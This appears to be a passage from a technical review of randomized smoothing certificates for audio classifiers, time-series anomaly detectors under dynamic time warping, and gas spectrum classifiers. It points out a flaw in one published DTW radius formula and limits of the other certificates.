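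More noise would increase the certified radius, but only up to a point. Certifying a spoken command against a perturbation at −20 dB would require noise about 12 dB stronger than the speech, even with a unanimous vote.

Adding noise to the features gave a higher figure than adding it to the waveform for environmental sounds (68.42% against 65.53%) and a slightly lower one for commands (91.59% against 92.10%). These figures don't show which classifier is more robust, because one radius measures changes to the features and the other measures changes to the waveform. The features use a logarithm, which makes them very sensitive to changes in quiet bands. Raising a band's energy from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 changes its natural logarithm by 9.2, while adding the same energy to a band with an energy of 1 changes it by 0.0001. A barely audible sound in a silent band can therefore exceed a feature radius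 that a loud change elsewhere stays within. Converting a feature radius into a waveform radius would require dividing it by the Lipschitz constant of the feature calculation, but a logarithm has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero.

Clipping the noisy waveform to values between −1 and 1 lowered certified accuracy at σ = 0.0025 from 92.25% to 80.05% on commands and from 68.70% to 53.70% on environmental sounds. The certificate remains valid for the same changes to the waveform, but it applies to the classifier with the clipping step included, so it is misleading if the deployed system does not clip its input.

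Park and colleagues also found that clipping made the total change to a command about 270 times as large as the added noise. Most of that change is unrelated to the noise, because they had scaled the recordings to a root-mean-square value of 1. Many samples therefore already lay outside the range from −1 to 1, and clipping would have distorted the clean recording almost as much.

Park and colleagues cite earlier work that applied smoothing to speech, by Olivier and Raj (2021) on speech recognition and by Korzh and colleagues (2025) on speaker recognition. Speech recognition needs more than the basic vote because its output is a sentence. If every noisy copy produces a slightly different transcript, no transcript gets a majority, even when most of the words agree.

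### Certificates that tolerate stretching in time

Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures the distance between two series while allowing for small delays, which the ℓ2 norm exaggerates. It stretches or compresses parts of the series to align them as closely as possible, then takes the square root of the sum of squared differences between matched values. The series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) have an ℓ2 distance of 1.41 but a DTW distance of 0, because DTW can match their peaks.

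*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first certificate for this distance, for detectors that flag unusual stretches of data. Such a detector computes an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a series, takes the median of their scores, and obtains an ℓ2 radius r within which the decision cannot change.

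To convert r into a DTW radius, they use the range of values near each time step. With an allowed shift of w steps, let Δᵢ be the largest difference between the value at step i and any value up to w steps away. Let V be the square root of the summed squares of all Δᵢ, and M the largest Δᵢ. Their certified DTW radius is zero if r ≤ V, and otherwise

√(M² + r² − V²) − M

The condition r > V is necessary for the argument because shifts within the window add nothing to the DTW distance, so even a very small DTW radius has to cover them. V limits how far these shifts can move the series in the ℓ2 norm. A series that changes quickly has a large V and is hard to certify.

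However, the formula gives radii that are too large. For the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) with shifts of one step, V = 1.73 and M = 1, so if r = 3, the formula gives a DTW radius of 1.65. The series (0, 2.13, −1.13, 0, 0) is within that radius, at a DTW distance of 1.60 from the original, but its ℓ2 distance of 3.01 exceeds r, so the smoothing guarantee does not cover it. The formula accounts only for a perturbation that goes beyond the nearby range at a single time step, but spreading the excess over several steps moves the series further. A radius of r − V, or 1.27 here, is safe, because the free shifts move the series by at most V and the rest of the perturbation moves it by at most the DTW distance.

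The error does not affect which inputs receive a non-zero radius, since r has to exceed V in either case. With σ = 0.5, the share of inputs with a non-zero radius ranged from 10.56% to 99.86% across three detectors and eight datasets. The highest share came from a credit card fraud detector. Its decisions were stable, but smoothing had made it almost useless, reducing its F1 score from 0.192 to 0.003.

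Liu and colleagues also attacked the detectors with a DTW budget of 1.0. On one dataset, the F1 score was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with ordinary smoothing and 0.948 with their method. A likely cause of this improvement is the way the method smooths the scores, using a median and a denoising step. The certificate cannot be the cause, because it only provides a radius and does not change the decisions.

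### Gas spectra

Smoothing has also been used in chemical sensing. A laser sensor can identify a gas by the wavelengths of light it absorbs. In *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection in Complex Environments*, Sy (2025) developed a smoothed classifier called VOC-certifire for twelve volatile organic compounds and tested it on simulated and measured spectra.

Pressure is particularly difficult for these sensors because it broadens the absorption lines, so the same gas can produce quite different spectra. Sy trained on spectra with artificially broadened lines, added noise and shifted baselines. The Gaussian smoothing theorem covers broadening only if the total change in the spectrum stays within the certified ℓ2 radius. Beyond that radius, the classifier depends on what it learned from the artificial examples, as does an image classifier trained on altered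 pictures.
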